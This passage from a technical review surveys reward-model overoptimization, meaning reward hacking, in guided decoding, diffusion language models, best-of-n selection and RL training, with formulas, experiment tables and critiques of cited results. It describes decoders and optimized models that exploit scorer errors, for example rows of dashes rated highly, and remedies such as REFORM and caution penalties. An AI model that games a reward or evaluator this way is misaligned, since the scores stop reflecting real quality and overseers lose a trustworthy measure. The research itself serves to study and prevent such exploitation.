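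Tae and colleagues tested different values of the guidance weight η on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses to general instructions with those of a reference model. Without guidance, TESS 2 won 63.1% of the comparisons. At η = 0.25, the score was about 3 points higher. Somewhat higher weights still gave a small benefit. At much higher weights, the responses consisted mostly of dashes, because the reward model's gradient overwhelmed TESS 2's predictions. They note that these responses still received high reward, and compare this to reward hacking in training.

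The dashes fit the definition of exploitation better than anything in the ARGS or RAD curves. The reward model scored them highly, the judge's scores fell, and a row of dashes is clearly not a helpful answer. However, their reward may not have been higher than that of the good responses at η = 0.25. If the reward had already peaked, the last part of the sweep would combine overrated text with a decoder that was getting worse at finding high-reward text.

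The modest gain is less certain than the collapse. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 63% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and a 3-point improvement could be partly luck. Tae and colleagues also saw the AlpacaEval score drop when they ran the model for more than 500 rounds. They attribute the drop to repetition, which made the text more predictable and less varied. Since that experiment varied computing time rather than guidance, a diffusion model can degenerate for reasons unrelated to a reward model.

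Tejaswi and colleagues tested their own method, EntRGi, with a separate judge at every setting. They guided Dream, a diffusion model with 7 billion parameters, using three reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. In each round, the program takes M steps to increase the reward before it commits to any tokens. Raising M from 1 to 5 strengthens guidance, but differs from making each step larger. The program recomputes the slope after every step, so five small steps can follow a curve that one large step would overshoot.

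Two models scored the finished responses. The guiding reward model gave the proxy score, recorded as the highest value among four responses to each prompt. The outside judge was LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model for evaluating text. The prompts came from RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and RM-Bench.

On JudgeBench and RM-Bench, both the reward and LMUnit's score improved up to about three or four steps and then got worse. These results resemble the ARGS curve, where the proxy also falls. On RewardBench 2, the reward generally kept rising up to M = 5, while LMUnit's score collapsed beyond M = 4. Tejaswi and colleagues interpret this as overoptimization, which is defined by a proxy score rising while an outside judgement falls.

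The evidence is limited because the collapse occurs at the very end of the sweep and the results are averages over the three reward models, so one model may account for much of the collapse. LMUnit is also a language model and makes errors, but it didn't guide the decoder, so the guidance didn't directly push the text toward or away from those errors.

At every open position, EntRGi sets the mixture of average and drawn embeddings by a simple formula:

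input = (1 − a) · average embedding + a · drawn token's embedding

a = H / log K

H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures its uncertainty, and K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The weight a is 0 when the model is certain of a token and 1 when it considers all tokens equally likely. The maximum entropy for Dream is about 11 nats. Early in a response, an entropy of 4 to 6 nats is common, so a is about 0.36 to 0.55 and the reward model receives an input near the midpoint.

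Tejaswi and colleagues argue that this strictly improves on APS, an earlier method that always uses the drawn token. But their argument assumes that a reward model is reliable close to a real token, and near the midpoint the input may not be very close to one.

The main EntRGi experiment used M = 3 and the reward model with 1.7 billion parameters. The baseline drew four unguided responses and kept the best. Compared with this baseline, EntRGi raised the average reward of the four responses from 1.38 to 2.20 on RewardBench 2, from −0.84 to 0.02 on JudgeBench and from 2.98 to 3.41 on RM-Bench. On the same sets, the scores from LMUnit, the outside judge, rose from 4.15 to 4.25, from 3.91 to 3.98 and from 4.02 to 4.04 respectively, with margins of error between 0.01 and 0.03. LMUnit's scores therefore support an improvement on the first two sets of prompts, but on RM-Bench they hardly changed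 even though the reward rose clearly.

EntRGi's advantage over simpler gradient guidance was smaller still. Guidance with the plain average embedding got LMUnit scores of 4.22, 3.97 and 4.02 on the same three sets, so the entropy weighting added between 0.01 and 0.03. Using a better reward model, with 4 billion parameters instead of 0.6 billion, made more difference. It raised EntRGi's average LMUnit score from 4.04 to 4.12 and APS's from 4.00 to 4.08.

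EntRGi still overoptimized at five steps, despite its weighting. This makes sense, because the weighting addresses errors in the slope but doesn't change how the reward model scores finished text. If a reward model overrates some kind of text, a more accurate slope may even lead to that text faster.

Tejaswi and colleagues also guided LLaDA, a diffusion model whose tokenizer only partly matches those of the reward models. Rewards rose again, by an average of 0.77 on RewardBench 2 with one reward model. But the main results for LLaDA list only scores from the reward model that guided the text, so we can't use them to distinguish better text from exploitation of that model.

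### Comparing the sweeps

The table compares the results. Arrows run from weaker to stronger guidance, and a dash means the sweep has no figure for that entry. For ARGS, the first number is without guidance and the second is with w = 1.5.

| Method and goal | Base model | Scorer | Strengths | Proxy score | Independent measure | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS, helpful and harmless responses | LLaMA 7B | Reward model, 74.58% accurate | w = 0 → 1.5 → higher | 5.73 → 6.87 → lower | GPT-4 at w = 1.5 only: equal or better in 64% | Coherence 0.544 → 0.526 → lower |
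| FUDGE, topics | GPT-2 Medium | Predictor of listed words | λ = 2 → 4 → 8 | — | Unlisted topic words per text: 0.49 → 0.59 → 0.76 | Perplexity 38.6 → 40.7 → 56.5 |
| RAD, less toxicity | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 Small, trained on rated comments | β = 10 → 100 → 300 | — | Perspective: 0.265 → 0.148 → 0.099 | Perplexity 12.54 → 13.7 → 19.97 |
| RAD, less toxicity | LLaMA 65B | Same as above | β = 20 → 200 → 500 | — | Perspective: 0.288 → 0.197 → 0.133 | Perplexity 11.30 → 14.58 → 28.64 |
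| RAD, positive sentiment | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 Small, trained on reviews | β = 10 → 30 → 60 | — | Classifier with shared training data: 20% → 44% → 53% positive | Perplexity 12.86 → 16.7 → 25.06 |
| TESS 2, following instructions | Mistral 7B, turned into a diffusion model | Mistral 7B reward model | η = 0 → 0.25 → much higher | High for the final dashes | AlpacaEval: 63.1 → about 66 → lower | Readable → mostly dashes |
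| EntRGi, RewardBench 2 | Dream 7B, a diffusion model | Three reward models, 0.6B to 4B | M = 1 → 5 | Roughly rising | LMUnit: collapse beyond M = 4 | — |
| EntRGi, JudgeBench and RM-Bench | Dream 7B | Same as above | M = 1 → 3 or 4 → 5 | Up, then down | LMUnit: up, then down | — |

The table lists no proxy scores for FUDGE or RAD, and only one independent measurement for ARGS. Showing where exploitation begins requires both proxy scores and independent measurements as guidance strength rises, so none of these three token-by-token sweeps can show it. The sweeps that pair a proxy with an independent measure are of diffusion models.

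Gradient guidance in diffusion models can probably exploit a reward model more easily than guidance in token-by-token decoders can. It isn't limited to a list of k candidates, and in TESS 2 it can push every position toward the same token up to 100 times. The reward model also has to score averaged embeddings during generation.

TESS 2 gives the reward model a draft of the full response in every round. The dashes in its output therefore can't result from scoring truncated text, which suggests that the reward model overrates some complete responses. A token-by-token decoder using the same reward model would have this weakness too, and could also suffer from errors in scoring prefixes. Whether it would write the dashes depends on the base model. Most answers are unlikely to begin with a dash, but after several dashes the base model may well assign a high probability to another, and the list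 of k candidates would then not exclude it.

The diffusion results are good evidence that reward models contain errors of this kind and that strong guidance can exploit them. We can infer little from them about how strong token-by-token guidance must be to do the same, because no calculation converts values of η and M into values of β.

Work on more recent ordinary language models has mostly varied something other than guidance strength. For example, *Adaptive Blockwise Search* evaluated eight models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, but it varied the number of candidates drawn at each stage of a response and always kept the best. Fadeeva and colleagues varied guidance strength and used accuracy as an independent measure, but they guided whole reasoning steps rather than tokens.

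Repeating the RAD or ARGS sweep on a current model would probably shift the curves even with the same scorer. Models trained to follow instructions often put most of the probability on a few tokens. This raises the β at which a bad token wins, so a given β looks safer.

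## Comparison with overoptimization in training and in best-of-n selection

Researchers have measured overoptimization more systematically in training and in best-of-n selection than in guided decoding. All three methods push text toward higher scores from an imperfect scorer, so results for the first two may help predict the effects of strong guidance. The main difference is that training and best-of-n score complete responses, whereas a token-level decoder depends on scores for prefixes.

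### A reward model in place of people

Measuring the intended property at many levels of optimization takes a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. In each pair of responses to the same prompt, they labelled the one with the higher score from this "gold" model as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against a smaller model's score (the proxy) and recorded the gold model's score as the independent measure.

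They optimized in two ways. One was best-of-n. The other was PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

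R is measured from the initial model's average, and a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The other curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, to test the formula's predictions. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the initial model, because its slope there is infinite.

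They connect the two constants with different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and each extra point of proxy brings on average this many points of gold:

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. This kind of error lowers a, but it can't make the gold score fall, because the real fraction of each gain is always positive. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall to text unlike the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, so the reward model learns to favor length even where more length no longer helps. They expect errors like this to account for most of b.

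### The effects of scorer size, data and a KL penalty

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. As their size grew, *b* shrank smoothly for both methods, and in reinforcement learning the same value of *a* fitted reward models of every size.

More data also helped, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The gold score improved when the reward model was trained once on four times as many comparisons, but not when it was trained four times on the same ones.

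The size of the language model mattered less. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. If this holds for guided decoding, a better base model will not by itself make a scorer safer to follow.

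A KL penalty lowers the reward during training by a multiple of the divergence. In these experiments, it raised the proxy score a model could reach at a given divergence, but not the gold score. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it through overoptimization. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods. So we can't estimate a guided decoder's overoptimization by looking up its KL divergence on one of their curves. They listed GeDi-style guidance, in which classifiers steer decoding, among the forms of optimization still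 to be explored.

### Later tests

The curve for reinforcement learning also fits some methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the fit with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length in the training objective did not prevent the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

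Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the effect of data that Gao and colleagues had left without a formula. In their mathematical model, the gold scores of different responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Someone who has seen M comparisons then chooses a response. Whatever the method of choosing, the average gain in gold score is at most

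σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. The first part of the minimum explains why the gold score initially grows with √KL. The second part is a ceiling set by the data. With 300,000 comparisons and an invented p of 0.01, it takes over at about 8.7 nats, and moving further from the base model cannot raise the bound. A guided decoder that shifts each token by 0.1 nats would pass that point after 87 tokens.

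That figure is only an illustration. In the mathematical model, comparisons provide no information about responses outside the dataset, whereas a real reward model learns patterns that apply to new text.

The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score under best-of-n closely followed √(log M), which increases by only 40% over this 500-fold increase in data. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √(log M) (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), but for the two larger ones √(log M) fitted significantly better. Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the trend may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons. They did not test human preferences or actual training.

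Their second method, exponential tilting, is closer to guided decoding because it applies the decoding rule to whole responses instead of tokens. It multiplies the probability of each complete response by exp(β · r), where r is the response's proxy score, and renormalizes. Aouad and colleagues approximated it by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, and the peak gold score followed the same trend as with best-of-n.

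### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) studies methods that fall between ordinary sampling and best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · r). At λ = 0, all n are equally likely, so the result is an ordinary sample from the base model. As λ grows, the method approaches best-of-n.

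Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, generates that many responses and keeps the best. It has only one setting, μ, which is an advantage over soft best-of-n. If the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, it also closely matches exponential tilting. When the two methods give the same average proxy score, their KL divergences differ by at most 0.007 nats.

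To predict how the true reward changes, Khalaf and colleagues replace each proxy score with its percentile u among the base model's responses. Best-of-n then returns a response at percentile u with density n · u^(n−1), which shifts toward 1 as n grows. Their Theorem 1 has three main conditions:

- Raising the method's setting always shifts probability from lower to higher percentiles, so that the ratio of the new density to the old one increases with u.
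- The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with the setting also increases with u.
- The true reward is bounded and, after adding a constant if necessary, never negative.

According to the theorem, the average true reward then either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. Best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson meet the conditions, but the guarantee doesn't cover soft best-of-n. A corollary derives the shape from how the true reward changes at the lowest and highest percentiles:

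| True reward at the lowest percentiles | At the highest | Average true reward as optimization increases |
|---|---|---|
| rising | rising | rises throughout |
| rising | falling | rises, then falls |
| falling | rising | falls, then rises |
| falling | falling | falls throughout |

Only the second pattern is the familiar rise and fall. An imperfect proxy can also produce steady improvement, even though Khalaf and colleagues call the result the inevitability of reward hacking.

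The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The expected true reward changes direction twice, rising from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falling to 0.05 at n = 45 and climbing to 0.99 at n = 5,000. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. Its conclusion holds for best-of-n if the true reward has a single peak across the percentiles, for example if quality rises with the proxy score up to a point and then declines.

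### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the tuning method of Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the setting where the average true reward stops rising. For best-of-n, it works as follows:

1. Draw responses from the base model and score each with both the proxy and a trusted measure, such as a stronger judge that would be too expensive to run on every response.
2. Convert the proxy scores to percentiles.
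3. For a trial value of n, multiply each response's true reward by (1/n + log u) · n · u^(n−1) and average the results. This gives the slope of the true reward with respect to n.
4. Adjust n until the slope is zero, using a standard root-finding method.
5. Round n to a whole number.

In one of their examples, the true reward is proportional to u¹² · (1 − u), so it peaks near the 92nd percentile. On a scale where the best possible response scores 1, the average true reward is 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 and 0.27 at n = 100. The average peaks where its slope is zero, at n = √156, or about 12.5. If the true reward has several peaks, however, a zero slope could mark a minimum instead, like the one at n = 45 above.

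Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They reversed the proxy's ranking within its top 5% to 20% of scores, which made the true reward rise and then fall as n grew under best-of-n. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ improved the true reward by about 10% over best-of-n from n ≈ 50 onward. Because they built the flaw into the proxy, the experiment shows that tuning can work but not how often it is needed.

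In a second experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a larger reward model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When overoptimization appeared, tuning n or μ found the peak, and tuning λ kept soft best-of-n near it even at large n. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best λ was zero. Current reward models are much larger than these proxies and should take more optimization to exploit.

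A developer could tune β for guided decoding much as HedgeTune tunes n, but it would take more computation. HedgeTune can reuse one set of base-model samples because the effect of n on their probabilities is known. A token-level decoder with imperfect prefix scores doesn't simply reweight finished responses by their scores, so the developer would have to generate new text for each β. Raising β can also violate the theorem's first condition by lowering the finished text's proxy score, as happened in the experiments by Khanov and colleagues.

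### Why a KL limit may not protect the intended property

A KL limit restricts how far the output distribution moves, but even a small movement can hugely increase the proxy score without improving the text if the scorer's largest errors are extreme enough. Khalaf and colleagues cite Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), who found that training with a KL penalty can still lead to reward hacking when the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than exponentially.

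To see why the tail matters, suppose an optimizer finds a rare, overrated response of average quality and raises its probability to 1%. The table compares two invented scorers. One has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the other has errors that exceed t with probability 1/t², for t ≥ 1.

| Base probability of the response | KL divergence, in nats | Rise in average proxy score, normal errors | Rise, heavy-tailed errors |
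|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 0.06 | 316 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.22 | 0.07 | 10,000 |

Looking for rarer responses soon stops being worthwhile if the scorer's errors are normally distributed. With heavy-tailed errors, a response a million times rarer requires less than three times as much divergence but raises the average score a thousand times more, so a KL penalty barely discourages the search for errors. The damage is limited because the other 99% of responses are almost unaffected, but the rise in the proxy is not evidence of improvement.

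A scorer whose output lies between 0 and 1 can't make such large errors, but a KL limit can still be too loose to prevent harm. If 0.67% of the base model's responses share some defect, a divergence of 5 nats is enough to make every response have it. The harm depends on how common the overrated text is under the base model and how far the method diverges from that model.

### How far each method can move

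Best-of-n can choose a response only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the response's base probability. Best-of-16 can therefore make a response at most 16 times as likely, and the KL divergence is at most 1.84 nats. In the example above, best-of-16 could return a defective response at most 10% of the time.

The corresponding limit for token-level guidance with scores between 0 and 1 is a factor of exp(β) per token, before truncation to the k most likely candidates. These factors multiply, so the limit for a response of T tokens is exp(β · T). Even at β = 0.1, the limit for 100 tokens is a factor of about 22,000. Actual increases in probability are usually much smaller, because a token gets the full factor only if it scores 1 and nearly all the probability is on tokens that score 0.

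A decoder that shifts each token by 0.05 nats of KL divergence accumulates 5 nats over 100 tokens, the same as best-of-n with n ≈ 400. At that n, best-of-n could return the defective responses 93% of the time, so it isn't inherently safe at a large divergence. It is protected mainly because it must draw hundreds of responses to reach that divergence, whereas a guided decoder can reach it while writing one.

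Accurate prefix scores would make the limit for guidance much tighter. If each prefix had the exact score for the chosen β, the factors at successive tokens would largely cancel. The finished response would be at most exp(β) times as likely, whatever its length, and guidance would be identical to exponential tilting. Training with a KL penalty targets the same distribution. In that ideal case, the parallel with best-of-n is close. Best-of-Poisson approximates tilting, and in experiments by Aouad and colleagues, more data changed the peak gold score in the same way under both methods.

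The following limits assume scores between 0 and 1 and no truncation.

| Method | Text it scores | Largest increase in a response's probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Complete responses | n-fold | At most log n − (n − 1)/n |
| Guidance with exact prefix scores | Prefixes | exp(β)-fold | At most β |
| Guidance with imperfect prefix scores | Prefixes | exp(β)-fold per token | Adds up over the response |
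| Reinforcement learning | Usually complete responses | No fixed limit | Tends to grow with training |

The strings of dashes from TESS 2 illustrate the difference. Suppose a base model starts a response with a dash 0.5% of the time and follows each dash with another 95% of the time. It would write 100 dashes in a row about 3 times in 100,000. Even if the scorer rated that string above every real answer, best-of-16 would return it only about 0.05% of the time. Suppose also that a prefix scorer rates each dash 0.3 higher than the alternatives. At β = 20, a guided decoder would write the 100 dashes in about two thirds of its responses. Best-of-n would need roughly 35,000 draws per response to return them that often.

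### Is best-of-n less prone to exploitation?

In the first version of their Controlled Decoding paper, Mudgal and colleagues claimed that best-of-n, which they call best-of-K, is "less prone to reward hacking" because it works on responses that are highly likely under the base model. But any particular long response is very unlikely under that model. It is more accurate to say that best-of-n returns only text that the base model wrote unaided.

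Their safety experiment offers some support. They guided a small PaLM 2 model with one reward model and kept a larger reward model for evaluation. The table gives the average safety scores of two token-level methods relative to the unguided model, at the guidance strengths where they report scores from both reward models.

| Strength | FUDGE, guiding reward model | FUDGE, independent | CD, guiding reward model | CD, independent |
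|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.034 | 0.981 | 1.066 | 0.948 |
| 0.15 | 0.965 | 0.959 | 1.002 | 0.961 |
| 0.20 | 1.034 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 1.023 |

At the lowest strength, FUDGE and CD both improved the guiding reward model's score, while the score from an independent model fell. At a strength of 2, the independent score had fallen to 0.836 for FUDGE and 0.731 for CD. Mudgal and colleagues partly blame overoptimization. Best-of-K, by contrast, achieved the best tradeoff between KL divergence and win rate, as judged by the independent model.

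The evidence is weak. The scores rise and fall irregularly and have no margins of error, and there is no score from the guiding reward model at a strength of 2. Best-of-K also used the reward model itself as its scorer, which matched human preferences more often than the prefix scorers did. Poor scorers could therefore explain the failure even if the methods are equally prone to exploitation.

A comparison within the same experiment avoids this last problem. Mudgal and colleagues used the same prefix scorers to choose among blocks of 32 tokens sampled from the base model. Safety improved substantially, although not as much as with best-of-K. This favors their explanation, since the base model wrote every block without guidance. But choosing among blocks requires fewer comparisons between nearly identical prefixes, so the scorer's noise may have done less harm.

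In another of their results, by contrast, responses became about three times as long when best-of-K selected for safety alone, while length stayed mostly constant with the block method. They suspect that the safety reward was accidentally correlated with length. If so, best-of-K exploited that correlation much more than the block method did. The base model often produces long responses, so choosing only from its own text offers little protection against a scorer that overrates length.

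Scores from the independent judge don't establish whether the longer responses were really safer, because both reward models were trained on the same preference data and may share the bias. Best-of-n seems less prone to exploitation that requires text the base model rarely writes, such as rows of dashes. This claim is much less convincing for ordinary text that the scorer overrates.

### Which results carry over

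The location of a scorer's errors matters for every method. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of using a score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and rewriting its prompt. It shows that distance from the base model alone cannot rank their vulnerability. A method may move far from the base model but produce text that the scorer judges correctly, or stay close and exploit an error. As in guided decoding, an error that raises every score equally does no harm.

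Wahi's example from prompt optimization shows that the visible change can be small. A revised prompt led a model to adopt the vocabulary that an automatic judge preferred. The share of the model's explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision at identifying defects did not improve. The paper reports no new experiments with language models, so it supports a way of comparing methods more than a measured ranking of them.

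Token-level guidance doesn't fit neatly into Wahi's categories because it leaves the model's weights unchanged, as selection does, but can make rare sequences common, as training can. So the fact that guidance and best-of-n both use a frozen model isn't enough reason to apply a numerical limit for best-of-n to guidance.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a common arrangement in which a safety model rejects some of n sampled responses and a reward model picks the best of the rest. Some unsafe responses get past the safety model. If they are overrepresented among the very highest rewards, the selected response becomes more likely to be unsafe as n grows large.

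Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and earn a higher reward than any safe response. The program then returns an unsafe response 63% of the time at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even when both scorers are almost perfect on average. If a fraction ε of the samples causes the problem, on the order of 1/ε draws are enough to find one of them.

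The lesson about averages applies to guided decoding too, because strong guidance also favors the highest scores. The formulas do not apply, because they require n independent samples from one distribution, and Wachi and colleagues explicitly exclude stepwise procedures such as beam search.

One of their bounds is more general. It covers any method whose output passes the filter, provided that the output distribution stays close to the base model's filtered distribution. They measure closeness with a coefficient C, the average over the method's outputs of how many times more likely each has become. If a share κ of the filtered responses is unsafe, the method's unsafe share can exceed κ by at most

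√((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

With κ = 1% and C = 2, at most 11% of the output can be unsafe. One form of pessimistic selection, which limits C, is also based on this bound. But with token-level guidance, C can grow very quickly. A shift of 0.05 nats at one token corresponds to a C of about 1.1. If every token shifts by that much regardless of what came before, the per-token values multiply to a C of about 14,000 over 100 tokens. The bound is then far above 100%, so any method satisfies it.

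## Ways to make the scorer harder to exploit

Training a reward model on prefixes, as Rashid and colleagues do, can make its scores for unfinished text more accurate, and EntRGi's weighting can make its gradient more accurate. Neither stops the reward model from overrating some finished texts. Other remedies correct those errors, try to detect them during decoding, or give the decoder fewer chances to exploit them. Most of the evidence comes from training or best-of-n sampling, so it applies only indirectly to token-level guidance.

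### Finding failures and retraining

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, turn exploitation into a source of training data. Their method, REFORM, uses guided decoding to find bad responses with high scores and good responses with low scores. To know which are good without asking people, it relies on the language model that writes them:

1. Train one language model on the preference data and another on the same data with the labels reversed, so that it writes the kind of response people rejected.
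2. Select the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are the ones the reward model separates most confidently. Earlier work suggests that these pairs influence training most.
3. For each prompt, let the reversed model write a response. At every step, choose among its five likeliest tokens, favoring a high reward and, to keep the text fluent, a high probability.
4. Let the normal model write another response in the same way, but favor a low reward.
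5. Keep the bad response only if it outscores the original preferred one, and the good response only if it scores below the original rejected one.
6. Add these pairs to the training data in the correct order and retrain the reward model from scratch.

In one example, the prompt asked for the best way to obtain someone's personal data illegally. The decoder wrote a misspelled answer that recommended "rattling" and listed Avatar and Bitfinex as security software. The reward model scored this answer 6.03, the preferred response 3.38 and the rejected one 2.84. Token-by-token guidance can therefore exploit an ordinary reward model with only five candidates per step. The example is weaker evidence of how often this happens by accident, because the model that wrote the text had learned to write bad responses. With ten or more candidates, the search found more overrated responses, but they were less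 readable.

REFORM enlarged a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, and the safety dataset BeaverTails from 73,907 to 81,297. RRM, a rival method that builds extra pairs from existing responses, used about eight times the original number. (REFORM's additions amount to two new pairs for every selected pair. This is odd, because the filter in step 5 should have removed some.)

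To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had Llama 3 70B pad the test responses, capitalize harmful words, repeat harmful phrases or misspell them. They then measured how far the reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranked correctly, dropped. On average, accuracy dropped less with REFORM than with ordinary training or RRM, although capitalization was a partial exception. On unaltered pairs, accuracy went from 63.28% to 62.69% on the first dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these differences amount to three and nine pairs and could easily be chance.

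The four alterations are a limited test, because a decoder guided by the retrained model would search for whatever errors remain. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that the model is robust in general. They used it in best-of-16, in PPO and in DPO (which trains a language model directly on preference pairs), none of which is token-level guidance. Readability held up in all three, and the responses were about as harmless as before or slightly more so.

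Retraining may make the reward model less sensitive to spelling and fluency, because some of the new pairs train it to score a garbled refusal above a fluent harmful answer. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that the base model should keep the text readable, and in their three tests it does, because each method limits how far the text can move from what the base model would write. A high β loosens that limit, so strong guidance could make the side effect worse. Retraining also uses only complete responses, so it leaves the scores of prefixes as unconstrained as before.

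The method requires a search, substitutes for human labels and a full retraining run. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs alone takes less compute, but it cut the model's accuracy on BeaverTails to 51.51%, close to chance. Adding a penalty for changes in the model's internal representation raised accuracy only to 52.32%.

### Penalizing unfamiliar text

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, leave the reward model unchanged and lower its score for responses unlike those the base model usually writes. Their method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations at an intermediate layer. The training text consists of up to 5,000 responses that the base model wrote to training problems, and it needs no labels. The predictor should be accurate on similar text and less accurate on unfamiliar text, so its squared error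 serves as a penalty:

cautious score = r(response) − λ · ‖predicted activations − actual activations‖²

Yu and colleagues tested this in best-of-n with Llama 3.2 3B. They trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, then used it on new GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500 problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each method's best n and then at n = 512.

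| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Caution alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline. Accuracy with caution still ended 1.5 points below its peak in Yu and colleagues' table, although they describe it as improving steadily with n. Their reported 15.5% improvement compares caution's peak with the reward model's result at n = 512. With both at n = 512, the gain is 9.6 points.

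A separate sweep used λ as a mixing weight, from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (caution alone). Accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2% at λ = 0 to 76.0% at 0.4 and 81.0% at 0.8, then fell to 79.8% at 1. When the predictor was trained to imitate a random network instead of the reward model, the best result was 74.9%.

Part of the gain comes from formatting. The prompt required a marker before the final answer, and familiar responses usually included it. In one example, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong and lacked the marker, and caution moved it down to 996th. On the two harder benchmarks, caution worked better alone than combined with the reward model, so the method was mainly picking typical responses there.

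The reward model can still overrate a typical response. If the base model often writes long answers and the reward model favors length, caution won't flag those answers as unusual. The proof that caution beats ordinary best-of-n excludes this problem by assuming that the reward model is exactly right about the familiar features of a response and wrong only about unfamiliar ones.

The predictor also has to be accurate, but a developer can't choose it by training error alone. A full-size version had about half the prediction error of a lightweight one (0.127 against 0.242), but accuracy at the largest n was lower with it (80.2% against 82.2%). Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger network could also predict the activations for unfamiliar text. The penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the response.

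None of this shows that caution works on prefixes. The predictor learned from complete solutions, so any unfinished solution may look unfamiliar. An equal increase in every candidate's penalty would cancel out, but a token that ends the response makes the text look complete and could get a lower penalty, so caution might favor stopping early. A good candidate that ends in the middle of a word might also get a higher penalty.

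Training the predictor on prefixes might help with both problems, but the predictor would still have to distinguish prefixes that differ by a single token. A guided decoder can also move further from the base model than best-of-512 does. Because the combined score steers the decoder, it could find text that the reward model scores too highly and the predictor scores as familiar.

### Combining several scorers

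If scorers make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Suppose each of m scorers has errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The error of the average then has standard deviation

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Averaging four scorers halves the standard deviation of the error if their errors are independent. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging four scorers reduces it by only 21%, and adding more scorers can't reduce it by more than 29%.

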